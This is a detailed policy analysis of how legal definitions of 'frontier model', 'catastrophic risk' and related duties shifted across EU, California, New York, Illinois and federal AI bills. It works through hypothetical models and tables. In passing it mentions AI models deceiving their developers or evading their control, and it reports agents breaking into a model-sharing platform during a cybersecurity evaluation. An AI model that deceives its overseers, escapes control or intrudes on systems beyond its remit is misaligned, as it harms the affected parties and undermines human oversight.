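Ansari concludes that the idea that training compute determines capability is now "empirically false at the frontier". That seems right if it means that training compute alone doesn't determine capability. Ansari's example, in which a model trained with 10^24 operations makes up for a hundredfold gap in training compute through extra computation during use, is hypothetical. Larger models can also make repeated attempts, and will often still do better with the same number of attempts. Ansari accepts that a training compute threshold remains useful as a first screen for models that deserve a closer look.

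### Three models under four tests

Three imaginary models show what the screen catches and misses. Model A is a general-purpose model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. Model B is also a foundation model, but its developer used only 5 × 10^25 operations and focused on computer code. It is very strong at hacking. Model C is a version of A that A's own developer has fine-tuned.

The wording of the cyber test in the last row comes from Biden's order. The test covers any model that can enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets.

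| Test | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption of systemic risk: more than 10^25 | Yes, 20 times the threshold | Yes, 5 times the threshold | Yes |
| SB 53's "frontier model": more than 10^26 | Yes, twice the threshold | No, half the threshold | Yes, because A's compute counts |
| FRONTIER Act of July 2026: more than 10^26 | Yes | No | Yes, because A's compute counts |
| Cyber-capability test | Unknown until someone tests it | Yes | Unknown, since fine-tuning may have changed the result |

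Both American definitions leave out Model B, the only one of the three that is certain to be good at hacking. California's definition leaves it out because legislators deliberately excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists that exclusion among the amendments to SB 53.

The EU's rule covers Model B, but only because its threshold is lower. The same presumption of risk would apply to a model trained with as much computation that could only write poetry. If B's developer had needed only 5 × 10^24 operations to train it, the presumption wouldn't apply, although the European Commission could still designate the model as posing that risk based on its capabilities, number of users and other criteria.

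Model B could also cross the American threshold later. If its developer used another 6 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26, and B would become a frontier model under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, even if the added training improved only its ability to write poetry.

B's status is less certain when frontier models are defined by rank. The Frontier Model Forum's definition allows a model to qualify through assessments of high-risk capabilities, so B's hacking ability could be enough. Brundage and colleagues use only general benchmarks, so B would fail their test if its general scores were more than a year behind. They describe the two definitions as similar and say the main difference is the inclusion of whole systems, but the choice of benchmarks matters more for a specialised model like B. As a remedy, they suggest setting one threshold for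 general ability and others for particular dangers, and covering any model that passes at least one.

Suppose instead that A's developer publishes the weights and a start-up makes model C by fine-tuning them for a week on a few rented chips. C still looks like a frontier model, because its total includes A's compute. Whether the start-up is a "frontier developer" is less clear. The FRONTIER Act uses that term for an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", and the start-up could argue that it only adjusted a model that someone else had trained. If fine-tuning counts as training, a week's work would bring a tiny company under some of the same rules as the largest laboratories, though the heaviest duties would still depend on its revenue and spending.

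### Same definition, different models

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a period when no leading model had used more than 5 × 10^25 operations, so a threshold of 10^26 covered nothing on the market. By May 2026, at least three models were above that threshold, according to Epoch AI figures that Caroli and Mehta report. A rule that had covered only future models now applied to existing products, although the threshold had not changed.

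The set could also shrink. If developers learned to build their best models with 5 × 10^25 operations, new models would stop entering the category, and SB 53 would gradually come to cover only older ones. Under the FRONTIER Act, the official who sets the threshold must consider advances in algorithms. Such advances are mostly a reason to lower the threshold, but the official may only raise it.

If frontier models are defined by rank, the set of them changes completely every year or two. The models that Bommasani and colleagues named in March 2025 were by definition among the most capable at the time, and by December 2026 all of them were more than a year behind. But under SB 53, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations remains a frontier model no matter how far it falls behind.

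Haslam's concept creep involves people using a word in a new sense. In these cases the sense stays fixed while the technology changes, but a developer can still gain or lose legal duties. Comparing successive drafts of a law won't reveal this drift, because it can happen without any edits to the text.

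## California's drafts, from SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislators repeatedly edited their definitions, although the models a definition covers can change even when its text does not. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047 between February and September 2024, the last of which Governor Newsom vetoed. The legislature amended the successor bill, SB 53, seven times in 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), before Newsom signed it on September 29.

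Two imaginary models, both trained from scratch, help show what the edits did. The *cheap model* takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train and costs $80 million. The *efficient model* takes 5 × 10^25 operations but performs as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26.

### April 2024: a new name for the same test

The early versions of SB 1047 required developers to determine, before training a covered model, whether they could rule out that it would have a "hazardous capability". A model had such a capability if, for example, someone could use it to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon or $500 million in damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer that could rule this out made a "positive safety determination" and was exempt from most of the bill's other requirements.

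The April 16 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) renamed the "positive safety determination" a "limited duty exemption". The old name sounded like a finding that the model was safe, while the new one described the legal effect. The same models would have qualified under either name, because the developer still had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one.

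The same amendments changed "shall" to "may" in the sentence about making the determination. Developers no longer had to check whether a model qualified and could instead accept the full set of duties. The change was small because developers gained nothing by skipping the check.

A less visible edit, to the definition of "covered guidance", probably mattered more. Developers without an exemption still had to "implement all covered guidance", but legislators cut from the definition both the standards of standard-setting organisations and the practices that experts in universities and non-profits generally recognised. The definition still covered guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office, along with the industry's own best practices. Outside experts no longer had a say in the duties, which a reader could not tell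 from the duties alone.

### June 2024: from "or" to "and"

The May 2024 definition of "covered model" required training compute above 10^26 operations *or* comparable performance, while the final definition required that much compute *and* a training cost above $100 million.

In May, the cheap model qualified by its compute and the efficient model by its performance. Under the final definition, the cheap model fails the cost test and the efficient model fails the compute test, so the bill covers neither. (The final version also covered some fine-tuned copies of covered models, but neither of these is one.)

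The first round of Assembly amendments added the cost test to the bill on June 5. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) shows the test already in the text that the committee marked up two weeks later. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, critics had worried that the performance test would gradually come to cover smaller models.

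*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that the cost test changed nothing at first, because training a model with more than 10^26 operations still cost over $100 million. Paying $100 million for 10^26 operations is $1 per billion billion operations. If the price fell to 40 cents, a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would cost $80 million, and a developer could use up to 2.5 × 10^26 operations without exceeding $100 million. At 10 cents, the developer could use 10^27. Once the price fell below $1, the dollar figure would set the real compute threshold, which would rise whenever computing became cheaper.

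The bill would also have raised the dollar figure each year in line with California's consumer prices. The agency that would have set the compute threshold from 2027 could not have corrected for any of this, because lowering that threshold would not have covered models that cost less than the dollar figure. The Assembly committee said the legislature might have to act if models of this size became both cheap and dangerous.

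The May definition would have covered more models every year. Its performance test permanently used 2024 as the standard, so as training methods improved, models far behind the frontier would have passed it. The second definition would probably have covered a shrinking share of capable models. Both definitions used the term "covered model".

### June 2024: closing loopholes

The committee's own amendments in June mostly made the bill stricter. One of them, which removed the term "hazardous capability", was a smaller change than it looks. The bill had defined "critical harm" as any harm listed in the definition of "hazardous capability", and the committee moved that list into the definition of "critical harm". By itself, this did not change which harms were listed.

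The committee also rewrote an exception in the old definition, under which a harm counted only if it would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. The committee's example was an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree. The robot's creator could have used a knife instead, so the bill might not have applied. The new exception covered only harms from information that was already publicly accessible, so it would not cover the robot's attacks.

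The committee also removed the limited duty exemption, so that every developer of a covered model would have to comply. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, had complained that the exemption was unusable because a developer had to judge a model's capabilities before training it but could not test the model until it existed. The committee accepted this argument and added that a bill based on the risk posed by models above a certain size had little reason to exempt some of them.

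Three other edits in June concerned what developers had to do with dangerous models.

- **Copies.** The bill exempted "derivative models" from most requirements and counted an unmodified copy as a derivative. A developer could have trained a model, copied it to other machines and claimed the exemption for the copy. The committee replaced the term with "covered model derivative" and made developers responsible for these too.
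- **Release.** The bill told developers to "refrain from" releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The committee looked the word up in the Merriam-Webster dictionary, found that it can mean resisting a passing impulse, and worried that developers would only have to try their best. It substituted an explicit prohibition.
- **Shutdown.** Developers had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". After complaints from people who publish open models, the committee limited this to copies under the developer's control.

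The committee also required independent audits, starting in 2028. The final bill moved the start date to 2026 but no longer required an auditor's certificate to release a model.

### August 2024: the standard of care

The last major amendments came in August. Nathan Calvin explained them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The most important amendment replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care".

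The June version required a developer's written safety plan to give reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Reasonable care, the usual standard in American negligence law, means acting as a reasonable person would in the same situation. Calvin explained that models can behave unexpectedly and that nobody can foresee every harm.

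Suppose a developer runs every test that its competitors run, the model passes, and someone later uses it to shut down a power grid. Under the first standard, a court would ask whether the plan had given good reason to be confident that the model was safe enough. Under the second, it would ask whether the developer had behaved sensibly. The final bill listed four considerations for answering that question, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's safety plan, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the plans for similar models, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks. The comparison with competitors could have helped a careless developer if its competitors were careless too, although a court could still have found the whole industry's practice inadequate.

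The final text from the California Legislature attached these duties to critical harm:

- Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and adopt a written "safety and security protocol". The protocol had to specify protections that would satisfy the duty of reasonable care.
- Before release, it had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place.
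- It could not release the model, or use it for anything much beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
- Afterwards, it had to commission yearly audits, submit yearly statements of compliance, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Other August changes added to developers' duties in one respect and reduced them in others. Developers now had to publish redacted versions of their protocols and audit reports, instead of only sending them to the state. They no longer had to specify their tests before training began. The bill narrowed "enabling" a harm to "materially enabling" it, and anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model would not count as its developer. It also replaced "certifications" of compliance with "statements" and dropped the threat of prosecution for perjury.

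Civil penalties for developers' safety violations now applied only if the violation caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. For a model trained with $150 million of compute, the maximum penalty was 10% of that cost ($15 million) for a first violation and 30% ($45 million) for each later one.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the Center for AI Safety called SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, which the center's affiliated Action Fund had sponsored.

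The July 8, 2025 version of SB 53 kept SB 1047's label "safety and security protocol" but required much less of the document. A protocol could be legally inadequate under SB 1047 because its protections were too weak. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that SB 53 only required developers to say "whether and how" they assessed and reduced catastrophic risk. A company with a poor protocol could comply with the bill by describing the protocol honestly and following it. Because both bills used the same label, readers could have assumed that the earlier duty remained.

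SB 53 dropped SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, ban on risky releases, shutdown requirement and audits. It gave developers 15 days to report an incident, up from 72 hours. But it added a requirement that they publish a "transparency report" for each new model.

"Critical harm" became "catastrophic risk", and the minimum damage rose from $500 million to more than $1 billion. "Mass casualties" became more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. But the reporting rules became broader in one respect. SB 1047 counted a theft of model weights as an incident only if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, while the July 8 text of SB 53 counted any unauthorised access to them.

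| | SB 1047, final | SB 53, July 8 | SB 53, July 17 | SB 53, September 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label for the danger | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
| Deaths or serious injuries | "Mass casualties" | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Property damage | At least $500 million | Over $1 billion | Over $1 billion | Over $1 billion |
| Yearly revenue needed for full duties | None | None | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
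| Name of the safety plan | Safety and security protocol | Safety and security protocol | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework |
| Independent audits | From 2026 | None | From 2030 | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of compute cost, then 30% | Left blank | $1 million, then $10 million | $1 million |

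### July 2025: when 100 became 50

The casualty figure fell from 100 to 50 in July, before the larger September rewrite. The July 8 text has "more than 100 people". The amendments attached to the committee's July 16 analysis have "100 50 people", with the old and new figures side by side because the copy doesn't show strikeouts. The September text has 50, and the committee's September list of everything that had changed since July includes nothing about casualties. The new figure must therefore have come from the amendments that the Assembly adopted on July 17.

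The committee gave no reason why the number of victims in a definition central to the bill had been halved. It wrote at length about the amendments on transparency, audits and penalties, but its commentary still gave the old figure of 100 and described it as a high threshold that would catch "only the most dire situations". If the change reflected a new idea of what a catastrophe is, the committee did not explain it there.

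The other July amendments mostly strengthened the bill. Companies would have to state in their protocols the thresholds at which they considered a model dangerous, and whether they could shut the model down. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 did not require them to have that ability. Crossing one of these thresholds for the first time would count as a "critical safety incident", which the company would have to report. If an incident put people in imminent danger, the company would have to warn the authorities within 24 hours.

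The bill also required audits again, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. Auditors would have checked whether a developer had followed its own protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to judge compliance. But the committee narrowed the bill to developers with more than $100 million in yearly revenue, a threshold Anthropic had recently used in its own proposal.

### September 2025: a narrower catastrophe

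The bill had changed again by September 5. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the differences and included "narrowing and refining various definitions" in one entry, such as merging "dangerous capability" into "catastrophic risk". Comparing the texts shows that this entry covers some of the most important changes in the bill.

In July, a catastrophic risk had to involve one of four dangerous capabilities, which the bill defined separately. The merger moved these capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk, much as the 2024 committee had moved the list of hazardous capabilities, but this time the drafters also changed the list.

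The July list included the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The September text covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. Suppose a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack on several ports and causes $3 billion in property damage. Under the July list, this would have counted as catastrophic because the model assisted. Because the gang was supervising the model, the September text would count the attack as catastrophic only if the model also evaded its developer's or user's control. SB 1047 would have covered the attack if the ports were critical infrastructure and the model gave precise instructions.

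The rule for other crimes changed in a similar way. "Limited human intervention" became "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and murder and assault replaced the category of serious or violent felonies. A model that caused more than $1 billion in damage by arson would be harder to cover under the new list.

The September version also narrowed the kind of event that counts. In July, the harm could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the September version kept only "a single incident". The earlier hypothetical model that kills three hospital patients a week would probably have met the July 17 definition in its seventeenth week, with its fifty-first victim, because the killings look like a course of conduct. Under the final text, they are probably separate incidents, none of which reaches the threshold. At least for slow or repeated harms,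 this edit probably narrowed the definition more than lowering the threshold from 100 to 50 widened it.

### September 2025: which companies and models

The July draft used the compute threshold to determine which companies it covered. Once a developer had trained one model with more than 10^26 operations and met the revenue test, its duties extended to its other foundation models, although it could leave harmless ones out of its protocol if it explained why. The September draft applied the threshold to each model instead, so most of the bill no longer covered the smaller models of a developer that had also trained a "frontier model".

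| Version | Cheap model (2 × 10^26, $80 million) | Efficient model (5 × 10^25) |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, May 2024 | Covered | Covered |
| SB 1047, final | Not covered | Not covered |
| SB 53, July 8, 2025 | Covered | Covered only if its developer had also trained a model above 10^26 |
| SB 53, July 17 | Covered if its developer's revenue was over $100 million | As on July 8, if its developer's revenue was also over $100 million |
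| SB 53, September 5 | Covered, with full duties only if its developer's revenue was over $500 million | Not covered |

SB 53 never included SB 1047's cost test, so California's rules again covered cheap models. They again covered efficient models only for some developers and only during the summer.

The September version reduced the duties of mid-sized developers and extended some duties to small ones. It raised the revenue threshold for full duties from $100 million to $500 million and created a lighter set for "frontier developers" of any size. These companies must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company with $300 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations went from full duties to light ones, while one with such a model but only $40 million in revenue, which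 the July 17 version had left out, acquired light duties.

### September 2025: plans, reports and penalties

California's drafts renamed the "safety and security protocol" the "frontier AI framework". Both terms mean "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so the renaming alone had no effect.

The required contents did change. The July version required a developer to describe its testing procedures and other safeguards "in specific detail", including how far outsiders could reproduce its risk assessments. The September version required it to describe how it "approaches" a list of subjects, which leaves out reproducibility and shutdown but includes the company's internal governance and its use of national and international standards. The September version also requires developers to comply with their frameworks and review them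 every year, though a company can still choose a modest framework.

Between July and September, SB 53 kept the term "critical safety incident" but narrowed its meaning considerably, so that developers mostly have to report incidents to the state only after someone has been hurt. Unauthorised access to a model's weights now counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a leading model's weights and nobody was hurt, the July version would have required a report, but the September version would not. Loss of control no longer counts if it only damages property, and crossing a danger threshold no longer counts at all. A model that deceives its developer can still trigger a report without hurting anyone, but only if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

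The audits due from 2030 were removed. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, but under the July amendments the $10 million maximum applied only to knowing repeat violations that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. The maximum for a first violation of that kind was already $1 million. For a late report that created no such risk, the maximum penalty would have been $10,000 if the company was unaware of the violation and $100,000 if it knew. The new maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

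The remaining changes were smaller. Companies no longer have to publish their assessments of the risks from using models internally. They must instead send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. A false statement about risk is no longer a violation if the company made it reasonably and in good faith. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, and the definition of catastrophic risk gained the exemptions described earlier.

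### Counting the changes

These amendments fall into three groups. Some changed only a word and left the models, harms and duties the same. Others changed a definition or threshold, so that existing duties applied to different models, companies or events. The third group changed what developers had to do, or the penalty for not doing it, without changing a defined term. An edit that did two things, such as renaming the certificates of compliance and removing the perjury penalty, counts as two changes.

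| Stage | Word only | Wording that altered scope | Duty altered, defined terms unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April to August 2024 | 3: safety determination renamed; hazardous capability folded into critical harm; certifications renamed | 8: covered guidance; covered model; exception for easily caused harms; limited duty exemption abolished; copies; full shutdown; "materially" enabling; $10 million for fine-tuning | 8: determination optional; release ban explicit; audits compulsory; reasonable care; penalties limited to harm or imminent risk; perjury removed; timing of tests; publication |
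| SB 1047 to SB 53, July 8, 2025 | 0 | 3: critical harm replaced by catastrophic risk; cost test gone and other foundation models included; broader incidents | 6: care replaced by description; release ban dropped; shutdown dropped; audits dropped; 15-day deadline; transparency reports added |
| SB 53, July 17 | 0 | 3: 100 victims to 50; $100 million revenue test; crossing a threshold becomes an incident | 4: audits from 2030; more disclosure in protocols; 24-hour warnings; penalties set |
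| SB 53, September | 1: protocol renamed framework | 7: course of conduct removed; dangerous capabilities merged and narrowed; frontier models only; $500 million and a lighter tier; incidents; exemptions; whistleblowers | 5: audits dropped; framework contents; penalty cut; good-faith statements; internal assessments confidential |
| Total | 4 | 21 | 23 |

Four of the 48 changes altered only a word. The classification of some others is debatable. For instance, the committee presented the prohibition that replaced "refrain" as a clarification, and Calvin presented "reasonable care" in much the same way. Moving every such clarification into the first column might double its total, but it would still be by far the smallest column.

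The sources probably understate how many edits changed only the wording. Committee analysts write mainly about changes that matter and group the rest under phrases such as "various language changes", so a line-by-line comparison of all the versions would find many more. The count is better evidence about the other two columns, scope and duties. It shows that legislators changed duties about as often as scope, and that a term's name was a poor guide to whether either had changed. "Covered model" and "critical safety incident" kept their names while their coverage changed a great deal, whereas the protocol was renamed but kept the same definition.

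The totals also weight every change equally, so dropping the ban on risky releases counts the same as moving the date by which a developer must specify its tests. Someone else might have split the framework's contents into five changes, or merged the audits into one. The sorting also doesn't show anyone's motives. A definition may narrow because people have come to use a word differently or because a company asked for an exemption, and both changes would go in the middle column.

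The two largest reductions in duty were the removal of the release ban and of the reasonable care requirement. Neither removal appears in a marked-up amendment, because SB 53 was a new bill and its drafters did not have to strike out text from SB 1047.

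## How California's definitions spread to New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, before Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 that September. The two bills used different definitions. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December, and on March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that replaced most of its definitions with California's. Illinois's law and two proposals in Congress used much the same definitions.

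This copying is the best evidence for the view that law shapes meaning. On that view, once one legislature defines a term, others adopt the definition together with its duties. New York fits this prediction fairly well, but Illinois kept the wording and added a heavier duty, and members of Congress soon began changing the definitions too.

### New York before and after

*New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, a comparison by the law firm Cooley, describes New York's new definition of "frontier model" as "lifted nearly verbatim" from California's.

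| | RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | RAISE Act, signed March 2026 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label for the danger | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Must come from a single incident | No | Yes | Yes |
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing, or distilled from a frontier model | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
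| Developers with full duties | Over $5 million in computing on one frontier model and over $100 million in all | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Independent audit | Yearly | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 in an emergency | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
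| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |

The lower casualty figure widened New York's definition of harm, but only for sudden disasters. The new "single incident" clause narrowed it for harm that accumulates slowly, as in the earlier example of a model that kills three hospital patients a week. The amendments also added a third way for a model to cause the harm, by evading the control of its developer or user.

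Any widening of the definition had little effect because the amendment also removed the ban on risky releases. Suppose a developer's tests suggest that its model could help someone release a pathogen that would kill 60 people. The ban in the original act would not have applied, because 60 deaths were too few to count as a critical harm. Under the amended act, 60 deaths are enough for a catastrophic risk, but a large developer may still release the model once it has explained in its published framework how it handles such risks.

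The changes to "frontier model" also widened the definition in one way and narrowed it in another. The earlier example of a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations but cost only $80 million to train failed the original cost test, but the amended act covers it. The original act covered models distilled from a frontier model. The amended act doesn't mention distillation, so a distilled model trained with less than 10^26 operations probably falls outside it.

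Basing the definition on revenue instead of spending changed which companies had full duties. A start-up that had spent $300 million on computing but earned $40 million a year was a "large developer" under the original act but isn't a "large frontier developer" under the new one. Lighter duties still apply if it trained a frontier model.

New York also added several duties. According to Cooley, they include a public report on each new frontier model and summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from a large developer's internal use of its models. A large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement about its ownership and paying a fee. So New York still has a condition on deployment, but a company can meet it by filing the statement and paying the fee, however dangerous the model is.

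### Where New York's wording came from

The original RAISE Act seems to derive from California's vetoed SB 1047. Both bills used the terms "critical harm" and "safety and security protocol", combined thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost, set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, required yearly audits and banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk. New York therefore seems to have borrowed from California's failed bill before borrowing from the law California passed.

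A definition can influence other legislatures even if the bill containing it is vetoed, because they can still copy the text. But SB 53 had two advantages over SB 1047. A governor had signed it, and companies were already complying with it by the time New York finished its amendments, since it took effect in January 2026.

Legislators can copy a definition with little thought about what the word means. California's legislators halved the casualty threshold in SB 53 to "more than 50" without explanation, and eight months later New York lowered its threshold to the same number. New York could do so without knowing what reason, if any, California had for defining a catastrophe that way.

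New York is still the clearest support for the view that law shapes meaning, because the duties in its law moved closer to California's along with the definitions. The governor had sought this change in negotiations, so it is hard to tell how much came from copying and how much from bargaining.

### Illinois adds an audit

Governor Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on July 6, 2026. By October, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) listed Illinois, California and New York as the states that had enacted laws to oversee frontier AI.

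Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the three state laws with a later federal draft. It treats their definitions of "frontier model", "large frontier developer" and "catastrophic risk" as a common set, including the "single incident" clause. Illinois combined this set with duties from both of the other states:

- Like California, it protects whistleblowers, and frontier developers must tell covered employees about their rights and give them a way to report dangers anonymously.
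- Like New York, it sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and makes large developers file information about their ownership.
- Unlike either, it makes large developers undergo independent audits.

California's legislators twice wrote audits into bills, but the law they eventually passed did not require them. New York enacted an audit requirement and then removed it. Illinois therefore adopted the definitions without the lighter duties that came with them in both states, which counts against the prediction that a state adopting the definitions will also adopt the duties attached to them.

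An audit makes it harder for a company to publish a framework and ignore it. But the copied definition limits what the audit is likely to achieve, because a stronger duty doesn't fill the gaps in a definition. California's framework only has to deal in advance with catastrophic risk. If an Illinois auditor checks a framework of the same kind, the auditor could approve one that includes no measures to prevent the hospital deaths.

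Illinois also has no licensing system for the auditors. Virginia's SB 384 orders only a study of licensed "independent verification organizations", which earlier versions of the bill would have created. Members of Congress put such organisations at the centre of their own proposals.

### A federal draft in June, a bill in July

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, a text that legislators circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. The draft ran to 269 pages and also covered layoffs, AI literacy and international standards, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the draft's core as the FRONTIER Act.

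The two texts show how a copied definition can change within seven weeks.

| | California's SB 53 | Great American AI Act, June 4 | FRONTIER Act, July 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe must be a single incident | Yes | No | Yes |
| Report stolen weights if nobody is hurt | No | Yes | Yes |
| Report a model's deception of its developer | Yes, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No | Yes, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
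| "Frontier developer" | Any size | Over $50 million in revenue | Any size |
| "Large frontier developer" | Over $500 million in revenue in a year | Over $500 million in revenue in a year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| Outside checks | None | Licensed verifier every six months for large developers | Yearly audit for large developers; licensed assessor for very large ones |

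The June draft had no "single incident" clause, so it would have covered the hospital deaths, but it may also have counted unrelated accidents with a popular model together as a catastrophe. Restoring the clause in July solved that problem but again excluded harm that builds up slowly.

The bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives keeps California's term "critical safety incident" but changes its definition. It covers any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control, even if no one is hurt. SB 53's July 2025 draft had a similar rule on access to weights, so the federal bill's definition restores a duty that California had dropped.

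A real event also prompted a proposed change to the FRONTIER Act. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. A month later, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the bill, wanted new language on containing models because of the incident. His request was a response to what AI systems had done and didn't depend on a new meaning of "safety" or "control."

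### From "expert-level" help to help "not publicly available"

Other parts of California's definition appear in the FRONTIER Act almost unchanged. The bill repeats the casualty and damage figures, the exclusion of equity losses and all three exemptions. It also defines a "frontier AI framework" in the same words as SB 53. So many matching details are hard to explain without copying.

SB 53's weapons clause covers only "expert-level" help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, while the FRONTIER Act's version covers help "that is not publicly available" and adds cyber weapons to the list. The Future of Privacy Forum lists neither change among the June draft's notable departures from state law, so both may have been made in the seven weeks before the bill was introduced.

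"Expert-level" describes how good the help is, while "not publicly available" describes how hard it is to get elsewhere. These can come apart in both directions:

- A model gives a would-be poisoner a simple laboratory tip that no book or website contains. The help may not be expert-level, so SB 53 might not cover it, but the federal bill would.
- A model gives expert guidance on growing a pathogen, and a rival's freely downloadable model gives the same guidance. SB 53 would still cover it, because its exemption for public information ignores information that comes only from foundation models. The federal bill has that exemption too, but a developer could argue that the rival had made the *assistance* publicly available, so that the weapons clause never applied.

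The new wording, read very literally, could even exclude help from any chatbot that the public can use. A court would probably reject that reading because it would leave the clause with almost no effect. It would be safer for the drafters to say that help from a foundation model doesn't count as publicly available, as they already do for information.

Adding cyber weapons closes a gap that California's legislators created. SB 53 would probably not cover the earlier example of a criminal gang that directs a model step by step through an attack on several ports, because the gang supervises the model. The FRONTIER Act would cover it if the model helped the gang build or release a cyber weapon and that help was not publicly available. But the bill doesn't define "cyber weapon", so the clause might not apply if the model only guessed passwords and guided the intruders through the network.

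### Who counts as "large"

The June draft kept California's revenue test for a "large frontier developer", which the news site ArcaMax reports as more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The July bill kept the term but replaced the test.

The first company is an AI start-up with $100 million in yearly revenue that has spent $3 billion on AI over three years. The second is a retailer with $20 billion in yearly revenue that has spent $400 million on AI over the same period. Each has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations.

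| | AI start-up | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Not large | Large |
| Great American AI Act, June 4 | Not large | Large |
| FRONTIER Act, July 23 | Large | Not large |

The same label therefore covers one company under California's definition and the other under the July test. The July test tracks AI spending more closely and seems better suited to the bill's purpose, because a retailer's grocery sales indicate very little about how dangerous its model is. But a reader who knew the term from California would misclassify both companies.

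The bill also created a third tier, the "very large frontier developer", for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months. A summary of the June draft from the Office of Congresswoman Trahan does not include this tier in its list of definitions. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the bill, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance.

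Each higher tier adds duties to those of the tier below, according to the July summary by the Office of Congresswoman Trahan (2026). A large developer must publish a framework and hire an independent auditor each year to check its compliance. A very large developer must also have a licensed assessor judge whether its framework and safeguards are good enough. The June draft required a judgement of this kind for every large developer. The retailer would have needed a licensed verifier twice a year under the June draft, but under the July bill it would need neither an auditor nor an assessor.

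### "Acceptable" as a balance of benefit and risk

The assessor applies the bill's standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning safeguards good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. California's law sets no minimum level for safeguards.

The bill doesn't prescribe a method, but an assessor could compare expected values. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that would do $200 billion in harm:

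expected harm = 0.001 × $200 billion = $200 million a year

The model fails if its expected benefits are $150 million a year, and the developer must then cut the risk by more than a quarter. If the benefits are $2 billion, the model passes without further safeguards, and it would still pass if the chance of disaster rose almost tenfold, to just under one in 100.

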